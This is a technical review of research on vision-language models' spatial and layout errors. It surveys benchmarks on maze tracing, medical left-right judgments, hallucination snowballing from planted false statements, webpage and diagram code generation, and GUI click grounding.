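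Showing models an image in more detail helps them much less with following lines than with telling fine details apart. *ResVision* tested four models on BabyVision with and without a method that resizes the image and lets the model inspect parts of it more closely. With the method, average accuracy on fine-grained discrimination rose from 42.3% to 78.1%, but accuracy on visual tracking, which includes the mazes and tangled lines, rose only from 40.0% to 50.7%. The smaller gain on tracking suggests that the models don't fail there mainly because the lines are too small or blurred.

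Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to language. They think people follow a curve directly, while a model tries to turn it into verbal instructions and loses track of it. If words were the only obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. The researchers tested this with three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. None solved any of the mazes or "Connect the Lines" questions. This doesn't refute the explanation, because these are different models with their own weaknesses, but it doesn't support the idea that drawing avoids the problem.

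### Distance between the parts

Models often did better on BlindTest when the shapes were farther apart, but they did worse on Berman and Deng's circuits when the ends of a wire were farther apart. In the single-color version of the circuits, each additional 100 pixels between the ends reduced the odds of a correct answer by 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84% for o4-mini and 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Models may do worse on longer wires because they tend to choose components near the port, rather than because they have trouble connecting distant parts of an image. A model with this tendency would be right more often when the wire is short. For Claude, distance mattered almost as much when each wire had its own color (a cut of 62% per 100 pixels), even though the model then didn't need to trace anything. This tendency would explain both results.

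In What'sUp, distance causes little difficulty. The model can locate each object separately and compare the two positions, and Song and colleagues' experiments on location IDs suggest that it does. The task is harder when a model must find one part to determine where to look next. Berman and Deng tested this with a "scavenger hunt", a grid of colored shapes in which each shape is labeled with the next one to visit. The model starts at a given shape, follows the labels for two, three or four steps, and names the color of the last shape.

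The human tester made no errors. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly better than the roughly 9% expected from guessing. The labels were legible, since o4-mini and two smaller models each read the top-left label correctly in all 20 drawings the researchers tried. But when o4-mini transcribed a whole grid, it got the labels right and some of the shapes and colors wrong. In the sample Berman and Deng read, all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came from confusing a shape with a similar one nearby.

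After a wrong turn, about 30% of the labels name a shape that isn't in the grid. A person would take a missing shape as a sign of an earlier mistake and go back. Berman and Deng saw no model do this, so one misread position usually determined the rest of the search. o4-mini's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. Length made no difference for most of the other models, probably because they were guessing from the start.

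### Shapes without names

A language model can use the names of cups and plates to record where they are, but an irregular outline has no name. Chen and colleagues argue that models compress such shapes into words and lose the small differences between them. On BabyVision's "Find the Same" questions, which require comparing very similar patterns, no model scored above 26.5%.

Berman and Deng tested whether models could tell if an object built from two to six geometric shapes was the same in two images. The second image showed the whole object moved, turned or resized, along with some distracting shapes. In half the cases, one part had also shifted relative to the others. When the parts touched, no model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the parts were separate, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 to 17 points higher.

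Perhaps a model can describe separate parts as a list of named shapes with positions but has no good description for a connected figure. The instructions could also have caused part of the difference. For separate parts, they specified that the object counts as the same after the whole is moved, rotated or rescaled. For connected parts, they specified only that an object is different if one part moves separately. A model could therefore have classified any rotated object as different, although two worked examples should have made this less likely.

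The three models improved by about as much in a version where the whole object stayed exactly in place. In that version, any visible change to the object means the answer is "no", so the model doesn't have to imagine a rotation. This suggests that rotation is a source of difficulty whether or not the shapes have names.

The *ResVision* results are also hard to reconcile with a purely verbal explanation. Closer inspection nearly doubled accuracy on fine-grained discrimination without giving the shapes new names, so many of the errors must have come from detail that was missing or too faint in the visual tokens. Names may still matter once the detail is visible, but none of these experiments varied names while keeping the shapes equally complex.

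### Models of late 2026

In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) compared six models in September 2026 on questions from 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision, PerceptionBench and BlindTest. They grouped the questions by skill and used the strongest suitable reasoning setting for each model. The human scores come from the original benchmarks. The table gives the results most relevant to layout, in percent.

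| Tested | 2D spatial reasoning | Locating a described object | Fine-grained discrimination | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.1 | 87.7 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 69.6 |

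GPT-6 Astra matched humans on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, 7 points ahead of the next-best model, but trailed them by 10 points at telling similar shapes apart and by 11 at counting. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so the gaps may already be smaller.

Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra needed higher reasoning effort to reach the human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Tools improved its counting by letting it point to each object and then count the points. Across the tasks they compared, higher reasoning effort cost up to 13 times as much as low effort, while tools increased the cost by at most 20%.

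*Perception Test 2026* (October 2026) describes frontier models as still worse than average humans at perception, especially spatial understanding. Its tests use videos, including some of walks through cities, so this assessment covers much more than flat layout.

BabyVision scores have risen even faster. In Kimi's July 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%, not far below the adults' 94.1%. But these models could run Python, while the January results came from models answering directly. With Python, a model can enlarge part of an image, or write a program that follows a line from each dark pixel to the next. In the same comparison, using Python raised Kimi K3's score on ZeroBench, another set of difficult visual questions, from 23% to 41%.

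The four models in *ResVision*, published in November 2026, averaged about 44% on BabyVision when they answered directly. Kimi's comparison used different models, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 90% comes from better perception and how much from tools.

### Shortcuts, repetition and training data

What'sUp's design keeps models from scoring well by relying only on expectations about the objects, but other benchmarks are more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. BabyVision limits guessing by offering answer options for only 135 of its 388 questions. Those questions have four options each, so a guesser would still get about 9% of the whole test, and Claude Opus 4.5's 14.2% in January was only slightly better.

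A model can also answer correctly after misreading the picture. Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in one leading model's reasoning for 29% of its correct answers. Accuracy on multi-step questions can therefore overstate how well a model reads the layout.

Answers also vary when researchers repeat a test. Gemini 3 Pro's overall BabyVision score had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points across runs, but its score of 55.0% on rotated patterns had a standard deviation of 15 points. Scores on single question types vary too much to rank models that score similarly.

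Changing the order of the images can be even more disruptive. Deng and colleagues showed models two views of the same scene and asked how the camera had moved. Swapping the views should reverse the answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer in only 59.7% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This task involves three-dimensional reasoning, so the result doesn't contradict the What'sUp scores, but it shows that a model that reads single images reliably can still be unreliable about how two images relate.

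Public test questions can also enter the training data of later models. What'sUp has been public since 2023, and some of the improvement on it could come from models having been trained on its photographs and captions. The BabyVision questions became public in January 2026, six months before Kimi's comparison. Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 training questions in the same way as the test questions. A developer could do the same and raise a model's score without using any of the test questions. Berman and Deng's programs can draw new circuits for every test, which prevents models from memorizing particular pictures, but developers can use the same programs to produce training data.

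### Questions chosen because models fail

How researchers choose their questions affects scores as much as any property of the pictures. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy layout questions correctly, and a tester builds a new test from only the questions it got wrong. The model's original answers score 0% on this test, though it rarely fails on ordinary pictures. If its errors were random slips, it would score about 95% on a second attempt. A low score on that attempt shows that the errors are systematic, but it doesn't show how common they are.

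Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) deliberately built *Blind-Spots-Bench* from questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. In October 2025 they asked students in a graduate AI course for such questions, then removed those that models solved easily and those that were too hard for people. Of the remaining 235 questions, about 43 require a written answer about an image, and the others are text-only or ask for a drawing.

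Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the image questions, at 66.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 58.7%. With so few questions, the standard error is about 7 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. No model scored above 60% on counting objects in images, even though these models are newer than the ones the students had tried, so the counting errors are systematic. The students and reviewers judged the questions easy for people, which is weaker evidence than a measured human score.

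PerceptionBench's questions were also written to diagnose weaknesses that models had shown on existing benchmarks, according to *HumanSightBench* (2026), a later benchmark of human-like visual perception. This design partly explains the low scores on PerceptionBench, so they don't contradict the high scores on What'sUp. A model could answer nearly all questions about two objects on a table and still fail a third of PerceptionBench's questions about visual relations.

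Selection is a weaker explanation for BabyVision's early results. Chen and colleagues took their question types from children's textbooks and developmental tests, and the steps they describe for choosing images don't include checking which ones models get wrong. The January 2026 score of 49.7% is therefore better evidence of a broad weakness at that time than a similar score on PerceptionBench would be.

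## Layout errors in descriptions and reasoning

In the tests described so far, a misread layout counts as one wrong answer. In a longer text, what the model writes after the mistake depends partly on what it has already written.

### How one wrong word leads to others

A vision-language model chooses piece number t of its text using the probabilities

p(y_t | image, question, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

so its own earlier words count as evidence alongside the image. Suppose a photograph shows a lamp to the left of a laptop. The model starts a description and, at the decisive word, gives "right" a probability of 55% and "left" 45%. It writes that the lamp stands to the right of the laptop. Nothing in that sentence shows that the choice was almost a coin toss. The model may then add that the lamp lights up the right half of the desk, because that fits. If the user asks which hand to reach out with to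 switch on the lamp, the model can answer "the right" from its own sentence, without using the picture at all. The added details make the description more convincing, although each of them is wrong.

In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model mentioned a bridge that wasn't in the image, then described its handrails. They call the bridge an initial hallucination and the handrails a snowball hallucination. Tong and colleagues had also noticed that GPT-4V backed up wrong answers with invented explanations.

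A wrong relation doesn't always lead to further errors, however. Many of the wrong rules that models wrote for the characters in GlyphPattern would have been right with a single word swapped. Two errors in the same text may also have the same cause, such as a blurry image. To show that the first error led to the second, researchers need evidence that the model would have got the second point right without it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, did this for text-only questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often justified a wrong answer with further false claims, but when the researchers asked about these mistakes separately, the models identified 67% and 87% of them, respectively.

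### Planting a false statement

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the same kind of comparison with images. They had GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe pictures, then asked a question about each error in the descriptions. More than 59% of the answers repeated the error on questions that the models could answer correctly in a fresh conversation.

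A larger test used false descriptions written by ChatGPT and inserted into the conversation as if the tested model had written them. One description places a large watermelon on the wrong side of the picture, and the user then asks which side the large fruit is on. One category of the 4,973 test items, "relation" errors, covers both the positions of objects and interactions between them. On these items, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.1%, and that of CogVLM, another open model, fell from 82.3% to 5.0%. GPT-4V dropped only from 58.5% to 45.2% and sometimes pointed out that the earlier description was wrong.

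Across all types of error, an irrelevant earlier exchange lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only 6 points, so the length of the conversation didn't cause the errors. An accurate description raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 89.3%. The model evidently relies on text about the image whenever it is available, which helps if the text is right.

It is less clear whether errors about relations spread more easily than other errors. Ten of the sixteen models repeated a planted relation less often than a planted attribute, such as a color, though in several cases the difference was tiny. GPT-4V did the opposite, switching 45.8% of its correct answers to the planted relation and 21.9% to the planted attribute.

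### When models correct themselves

Those models answered almost immediately. Newer ones write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to look at the image again. In November 2026, Lyu, Shi and Wang tested whether models use that chance (*Seeing Is Not Checking*, 2026). They planted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They counted only items that a model had answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one, so the model could evidently read the fact in question. In another version, they replaced the image with a written passage that contained the same fact.

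| Type of image | Correct after a neutral sentence (%) | Correct after a false sentence (%) | Correct after a false sentence, with text instead of the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3 | 49.8 | 86 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 79 |
| Rendered mathematics problems | 93.6 | 77.6 | 87 |

(The figures are averages over the ten models. The last column covers only items that a model could solve in both forms.)

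On natural scenes, the models corrected the false sentence only half the time, and they did no better on items that they had otherwise answered with a probability above 99%. They corrected it far more often when the evidence was written. The models differed greatly, with Gemma-4-26B correcting it on 84.0% of the natural scenes and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16.2%. Larger models did somewhat better. All ten models corrected the false sentence less often on natural scenes when it began with "Looking at the image".

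Recovery was more common on charts and mathematics problems. Lyu and colleagues explain that a falsified number tends to produce an odd result and clashes with what is printed, whereas a wrong color is as plausible as the right one. Their natural-scene questions cover colors, materials and states, so they didn't test positions. A reversed left and right would probably be about as hard to catch as a wrong color, since a cup is as likely to be on one side of a plate as on the other. Models don't always correct errors that produce odd results, either. In Berman and Deng's scavenger hunt, no model went back after a label had named a shape that wasn't in the grid.

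Models may fail to recheck the image partly because their attention to it declines as the text gets longer. Tang and colleagues observed this decline and attribute it partly to the rotary position code, which weakens the link between distant tokens. Declining attention can't be the whole explanation, because in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models that accepted a false sentence still attended to the object in question but almost never challenged the sentence. Telling the models to check made them reject true statements as well. Training them on examples of successful correction worked better, and it also helped with a wording that wasn't in the training examples.

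Natural errors may be harder to correct than planted ones. For the planted errors, the researchers chose items that the models can read, so a second look would have revealed the mistake. When a model misreads a layout on its own, the visual evidence is often weak or hard for it to use, and a second look may give the same wrong result. But the wrong sentence also does less additional damage then, because the model would probably have answered the later question wrongly anyway.

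### One wrong fact in a long description

To estimate how much harm spreading errors cause, we would also need to know how often descriptions contain a wrong relation to begin with. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) comes close to measuring this. The benchmark has 1,038 crowded images, including street scenes, documents, charts and screenshots, and 10,718 yes-or-no checks on what their descriptions must contain. Three leading models wrote and revised a reference description of each image, averaging 770 words, and people verified it. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, then turned these descriptions into the checks.

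About four checks per image concern essential facts, and about six concern details that models often get wrong. If r_i is 1 when a description passes essential check i and 0 when it fails, and d is the share of detail checks that it passes, its score is

S = (r_1 · r_2 · … · r_j) · d

The score is a product, so one failed essential check makes it zero. Suppose an image has four essential checks and six detail checks, and a description passes nine of the ten. It scores 5/6, or 83%, if the failed check is a detail check, and 0% if it is an essential one. An ordinary average would give 90% in both cases.

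Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest of the 25 models, at 70.1%, and GPT-4o scored 12.6%. Seed-2.0-Lite passed 95.6% of the essential checks but got all of them right for only 82.9% of the images. Wei and colleagues call this difference the "reliability gap" and take it as a sign that models recognize fragments without a consistent grasp of the whole. Seed-2.0-Lite's gap is about what independent errors would produce, since images had 3.9 essential checks on average and 0.956 to the power of 3.9 is 84%, so it doesn't show that one error leads to others. Across six models, accuracy on essential checks correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on details, but better models would do better on both even if errors never spread.

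The benchmark doesn't score spatial facts separately, although they appear in several places. The instructions for finding common errors list wrong relative positions, such as "left vs. right", as one of six error types. One of the resulting checks requires a description to identify the vegetable in the bottom-left corner of a display as broccoli. Wei and colleagues write that the essential checks for natural scenes emphasize spatial relations, but their prompt for producing those checks focuses on the main objects and actions and doesn't mention position. A description that reverses left and right in a photograph is therefore probably more likely to lose part of its score than all of it.

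The people who verified the reference descriptions reported that subtle preposition errors were common, even in drafts on which three strong models had agreed. One draft described a pig as "outside the pen" when it was in the doorway. Most models also did worse on screenshots than on natural scenes (59.1% against 79.2% for Seed-2.0-Lite). The researchers connect this with dense information and strict spatial constraints, but screenshots also contain more text, so the difference doesn't measure layout errors alone. Because a description fails a check if it leaves out the required fact, a low score can reflect omissions as well as misreadings.

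### Describing first and reasoning afterward

If models reason badly because they misread the picture, better descriptions should lead to better answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models have long done worse than people on such puzzles, and many researchers took this as evidence of weak reasoning.

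The experiment had two stages. In the first, a model described each image without seeing the others, so the description couldn't reveal the rule that connects them. In the second, a model received the images together with the descriptions and solved the puzzle. The researchers compared its results with those of the same model solving the puzzle from the images alone. They used Mini-ARC, which has small grids, Bongard-LOGO, where the solver sorts line drawings into two groups, and ACRE, where the solver works out which objects make a board light up. They also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and classified each failure as an error of perception or reasoning.

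| Puzzles | Model | Solved from images (%) | Solved with descriptions added (%) | Failures due to perception, images only | Failures due to perception, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

Adding descriptions raised the share of solved puzzles by 11 to 12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception. By the counts in the table, the share was 86% when the models had only the images and 65% when they also had descriptions.

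The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a puzzle that the model misread and couldn't have solved anyway counts as a perception failure. The percentages therefore don't show that perfect perception would have solved four out of five failed puzzles. In the table's samples, descriptions reduced perception failures by 41, but total failures fell by only 24 because reasoning failures rose by 17. Apparently, the model still failed roughly two in five of the puzzles it no longer misread, because of reasoning errors.

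LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles when it reasoned from GPT-4o's descriptions of the images, compared with 34.5% when it used its own. GPT-4o solved 93.0% working from the images alone. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore reason through most of the puzzles once it had accurate descriptions.

Better perception may not explain the entire gain. The descriptions also restate the puzzle in a form that language models handle well, and the prompts directed attention to objects, colors and shapes. Lyu and colleagues found that models check a claim against text more readily than against an image, which suggests that the form matters. The researchers also did not separate layout errors from other misperceptions, and while Mini-ARC depends heavily on where things are, ACRE depends mostly on which objects are present. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

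Worse perception doesn't always lead to worse conclusions. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) used two stages for a harder task, inferring from a video where a second person would think the camera wearer is. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which way the second person was facing, and a language model worked out the rest from Gemini's notes. When sound was added to the video, first-stage accuracy fell from 59.7% to 50.9%, but the best final accuracy fell only from 50.7% to 50.0%. The final answer may often not have depended on the detail that the first stage got wrong.

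### Left and right in medical images

A model can also get a relation wrong because of what it has learned about the objects. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. The models had to say whether one structure was above, below, left of or right of another, for example whether the left kidney was below the stomach. Half of the correct answers were "yes". The researchers rotated and flipped the slices at random, so knowing where organs usually lie didn't help, and they told the models to answer from the image, not from anatomy.

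All four models scored about 50%, which is chance level. For the left–right questions, the researchers also compared the answers with the organs' usual positions.

| Model | Left–right answers that match the image (%) | Left–right answers that match usual anatomy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus Pro 7B | 49.0 | 49.3 |

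GPT-4o's answers followed anatomy much more closely than the image. It may have ignored a layout it could see, or it may have failed to recognize the organs in a rotated slice and fallen back on what it knew. To find out which, the researchers put a letter, number or colored dot on each structure. When the question included both the names and the markers ("Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?"), no model exceeded 60%. When they removed the names and asked only whether A was below B, GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters, and Pixtral over 75% with dots. The images and markers were the same, so the organ names must have led the models to give answers that contradicted a layout they could read.

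Part of the effect may come from the word "right", because radiologists name sides from the patient's point of view, and a standard CT slice shows the patient's right on the left of the image. A model that used the patient's sides despite the instructions would lose points on left–right questions that mention organs, but not on questions about letters. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro had a more basic problem, since they also did poorly when the markers were on a plain white background.

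Mirrored anatomy is the critical test of whether a model reads the scan, because the image contradicts the textbook answer. In people with situs inversus, the organs mirror the usual layout, with the liver on the left. Suppose one patient in a thousand has this condition. A model that ignores the scan and always gives the textbook answer will be right about 99.9% of patients but wrong about everyone with the condition. Accuracy on ordinary scans can't distinguish it from a model that reads the image. Testers don't need to find rare patients, because flipping an ordinary slice produces nearly the same layout as a scan of mirrored organs. Surgery and tumors can also move organs away from their usual places.

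Wolf and colleagues measured wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, not harm to patients. The wrong-side procedures and wrong-level spine operations they mention followed mistakes by human radiologists. A model could plausibly write the usual arrangement into a report and base further findings on it, especially since false statements that sound normal seem to be the hardest to correct. But Wolf and colleagues didn't have the models write reports. To test this, researchers could have a model write reports on ordinary and flipped scans, correct only the statement about position in some of them, and count how many later findings change.

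## Layout errors in generated code and in clicks

A written description can mention "a row of buttons" without specifying where each button is, but the code for a web page has to specify their positions, and a click has to land on a single point. Both tasks can therefore reveal layout errors that a description would hide, though they can also go wrong when the model has read the layout correctly.

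### One word of CSS

Suppose a screenshot shows three buttons side by side, with a text box below them. Each button is 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, and the gaps between them are 10 pixels wide. To recreate the page, a model has to write HTML, which lists the elements and their text, and CSS, which contains the rules for arranging and styling them. The HTML puts the three buttons in one container, and the CSS arranges them:

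```css
.buttons {
  display: flex;
  flex-direction: row;
  gap: 10px;
}
```

If the model writes `column` instead of `row`, the page still loads without an error, but the buttons are stacked vertically. The container's height grows from 40 pixels to 3 × 40 + 2 × 10 = 140 pixels, which pushes the text box and everything else below the container down by 100 pixels. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original would show differences all the way down the page, although the model made only one mistake.

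An error does less damage when the code gives every element fixed coordinates. If the model misplaces two of the buttons, the other elements stay where they are, though the two buttons may cover the text box. Developers usually prefer flexible rules like the one above because they let the page adapt to different screens.

A column in the finished page may come from a coding error rather than a misreading of the screenshot. Browsers stack many elements vertically by default, including the general-purpose `div`. If the model builds the buttons from `div` elements and omits `display: flex`, they appear in a column even if the model read the row correctly.

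*LATCODER* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example of this. When GPT-4V recreated an Instagram page, it vertically stacked elements that were side by side in the screenshot, although the prompt told it to "always get the layout right". We can't tell from the finished page alone which of the two mistakes the model made.

### Measuring positions instead of reading them

Gui and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having a program do part of the layout. The program looks for straight, single-color lines that cross the page without touching any text, and cuts the page into blocks along them. The model then writes the code for each block separately. To assemble the page, either a program places each block at its measured coordinates, or the model merges the blocks, with the original image and the same coordinates in its prompt.

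They tested both methods on 128 web pages with complex layouts and measured the average difference in pixel values between copy and original, on a scale from 0 to 255. When GPT-4o wrote the whole page at once, the difference was 66.2. It fell to 58.3 when GPT-4o merged the blocks and to 37.5 when the program placed them. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost the same.

The models had the coordinates of every block when they merged the pieces, so they didn't need to read them from the picture. The gap between 58.3 and 37.5 therefore suggests that the models have trouble writing layout code. The gap probably exaggerates this problem, because a shift of a few pixels is enough to misalign a paragraph. The two methods scored about the same on measures less sensitive to exact position, and Gui and colleagues found that the merged pages often looked better.

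The models also still made errors inside the blocks, where they had to judge positions themselves. Even in simple designs, they sometimes centered the content of a small block at the bottom when it belonged elsewhere. These models date from 2024, but later ones make similar mistakes.

### What goes wrong in copied pictures

In *Omni-I2C*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recreate 1,080 charts, maps, circuit diagrams and other graphics in code. They then manually examined a sample of results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B. The paper gives the sample size as both 240 and 300, but 300 is more likely because it matches the stated 100 cases for each of the three models.

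The researchers sorted the errors into five types: layout, entities, text, color and code logic. Layout and entity errors together made up more than 60% of the total. An entity error is a missing or misinterpreted part, such as a resistor left out of a circuit diagram.

These labels don't cleanly separate misreading from bad code. In one case, a model's code didn't set the height of a container, so the colored blocks inside it collapsed. Zhou and colleagues classed this as a code error, though a viewer would see a broken layout. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew every element with the right text and color but arranged them wrongly. They classed this as a layout error, though either misreading or bad code could have caused it.

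The mix of errors depended more on the output language than on the model. Layout and text errors were especially common in SVG, a drawing format whose code often gives explicit coordinates for each shape. Zhou and colleagues think models lose track of the overall arrangement while writing long lists of numbers. But each language had its own set of pictures, so the SVG pictures may have been harder to lay out.

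In one SVG example, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B each redrew a map with cities and a river. They included all or nearly all of the required elements, but only 32.3% of the checked values, such as colors, marker sizes and city coordinates, exactly matched the original code. Even a tiny shift counted as an error. A model that scored the maps visually gave Gemini's 92 out of 100.

Zhou and colleagues overlaid a grid on the images, which should help if models misplace shapes because they can't estimate coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual score for SVG barely changed, from 70.2 to 70.3. Its score for LaTeX, a typesetting language also used for diagrams, fell from 52.6 to 35.4, perhaps because the grid obscured fine details. This is only weak evidence that coordinates aren't the difficulty, because the model may also have been unable to use the grid.

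*WebCompass* (Lei, Che et al., 2026) compared errors in websites that models built from different kinds of input. When the input was a written specification, the most common error was a missing feature. When it was a set of screenshots, as in 109 of the tasks, errors shifted toward layout, color and other visual differences. A screenshot fixes every position, while a written specification leaves most of them open, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that models are worse at layout when they work from pictures.

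The type of input made little difference when models edited or repaired existing websites. Lei and colleagues conclude that the main weakness in those tasks is reasoning, not perception. However, the models also received the website's code, which already specifies the layout, so they could do much of the work without reading the screenshot.

### Separating misreading from bad code

Drawing tasks for schoolchildren are a better way to separate the causes. In turtle graphics, a program draws by steering a pen with commands such as "forward 50" and "left 90". In *TURTLEAI*, Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) asked models to write Python code that redraws 102 figures from a platform where children in grades 3 to 6 learn programming. They ignored differences in overall size, position on the page and line width when comparing the drawings with the originals.

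OpenAI's o3 redrew 40.2% of the figures correctly, GPT-5 27.5% and GPT-4o 26.5%. Wen and colleagues examined the code, drawings and explanations from three other sets of attempts, by GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B and a version of Qwen2-VL-72B that they had trained further. They assigned each failure to its main cause. If a model misjudged the positions of two side-by-side shapes and drew one above the other, they counted it as a spatial error. If a model described a square correctly but wrote code for a circle, they counted it as a programming error.

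GPT-4o failed most often because of spatial errors and imprecise details, while programming errors were more common in Qwen2-VL-72B. Further training on 738,126 generated examples raised Qwen's success rate from 10.8% to 35.3% (11 figures to 36). Programming errors fell from 30.4% to 6.9% (31 figures to 7), which accounts for almost the entire gain. Visual and spatial errors hardly changed. The training evidently taught the model to turn its reading of a figure into code, without making the reading more accurate.

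This is good evidence that the two skills are separate, but the researchers could check only what a model wrote about a figure, not what its features contained. A model may encode a figure well and still describe it wrongly. Training can also improve more than a model's code writing. When the team trained another model, Pixtral-12B, its success rate reached 17.7% if they adjusted the vision encoder along with the language model and 10.8% if they left the encoder unchanged, a difference of only seven figures.

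Models face obstacles besides layout in these tasks. When a person redrew all the figures by hand on a tablet, leaving the arrangement of the shapes nearly unchanged, GPT-5's success rate fell from 27.5% to 1.0%, while o4-mini's fell only from 36.3% to 28.4%.

Lei and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, with Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, on building websites from written descriptions, so neither model had an image to misread. The vision-language model scored higher on design quality (56.9 against 49.1), though its pages ran less reliably. Experience with images may help a model anticipate how its code will look in a browser. But the two models also differ in other aspects of their training, so images may not explain the higher score.

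### Clicking next to the right button

Models that operate computers receive a screenshot and an instruction and return the coordinates of a click, so code errors don't arise. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests whether such models can follow instructions like "click the icon to the right of Save". Its 994 instructions form 497 pairs. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and the same reference element, such as "Save", but the relation changes, for example from "right of" to "left of", so the correct target is a different element.

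Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models. On 185 human-checked instructions, it clicked inside the target 32.4% of the time, compared with 96.9% for humans. But the humans had a much easier task, because they only had to choose between the two outlined candidates, while the models could click anywhere on the screen. The human score also used the majority answer of five people. In the real screenshots, the typical target covered 0.05% of the image, which on a 1920 by 1080 screen is the area of a square about 32 pixels wide.

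Jahin and Parvez therefore also recorded where each click landed. The table combines the results of all 19 models.

| Relation | On the target (%) | On the other candidate (%) | Outside both (%) | Correct when on a candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8 | 1.6 | 83.2 | 90 |
| Above or below | 16.1 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 90 |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 89 |
| Position in a list | 31.1 | 6.8 | 60.3 | 82 |
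| Same row or same column | 4.7 | 1.7 | 92.5 | 73 |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1 | 4.9 | 88.1 | 55 |
| Inside or containing | 3.2 | 2.6 | 91.9 | 55 |

(The remaining answers contained no usable coordinates.)

Of the clicks that hit either candidate, 90% hit the correct one. Many more would have hit the other candidate if the models had confused left with right. Claude Opus 4.7 hit a candidate with 62 of its 185 clicks, and 60 of those 62 (96.8%) were correct, which is almost the same as the human score on the choice between two candidates. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from errors in locating the elements, not from misunderstanding the relation.

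Clicks that hit a candidate were correct 97% of the time for "left of" but only 72% for "right of", a difference that the average for left and right doesn't show. The models may be biased toward the left side of the screen, where many programs put their main controls.

The result for rows and columns is much less certain. The 73% comes from only 173 clicks. When the researchers also counted clicks that landed near a candidate, the figure dropped to 53%, about chance level. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked the same point for "same row as Paste" and "same column as Paste".

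### Why a miss is hard to interpret

A model can find the elements and still click outside both candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 clicked on or near the reference element in 28% of its failures, so it had found "Save" but clicked on it instead of its neighbor. In a quarter of its failed pairs, the two clicks were almost in the same place, as if the relation had made no difference. These could be failures of binding. A click on some other element on the correct side also counted as a miss, even though the model had followed the direction.

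The researchers also counted how many clicks landed within twice the target's diagonal from its center. In the computer-generated screenshots, 62–76% did, even for models that almost never hit the target itself. Jahin and Parvez interpret this as a sign that most errors there are slight misses. But the limit can include clicks in the middle of the wrong button. For a button of 100 by 40 pixels, it extends 215 pixels from the center, while neighboring centers in the row of three buttons described earlier are 110 pixels apart.

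Some misses could come from the software between the model and the screen. Several providers shrink large screenshots before the model receives them, and the model then gives coordinates for the smaller image. If a screenshot shrinks from 3,840 to 1,024 pixels wide, a click at x = 500 in the smaller image belongs at x = 1,875 in the original. Jahin and Parvez corrected for this, but any remaining mismatch would look like the model failing to locate elements.

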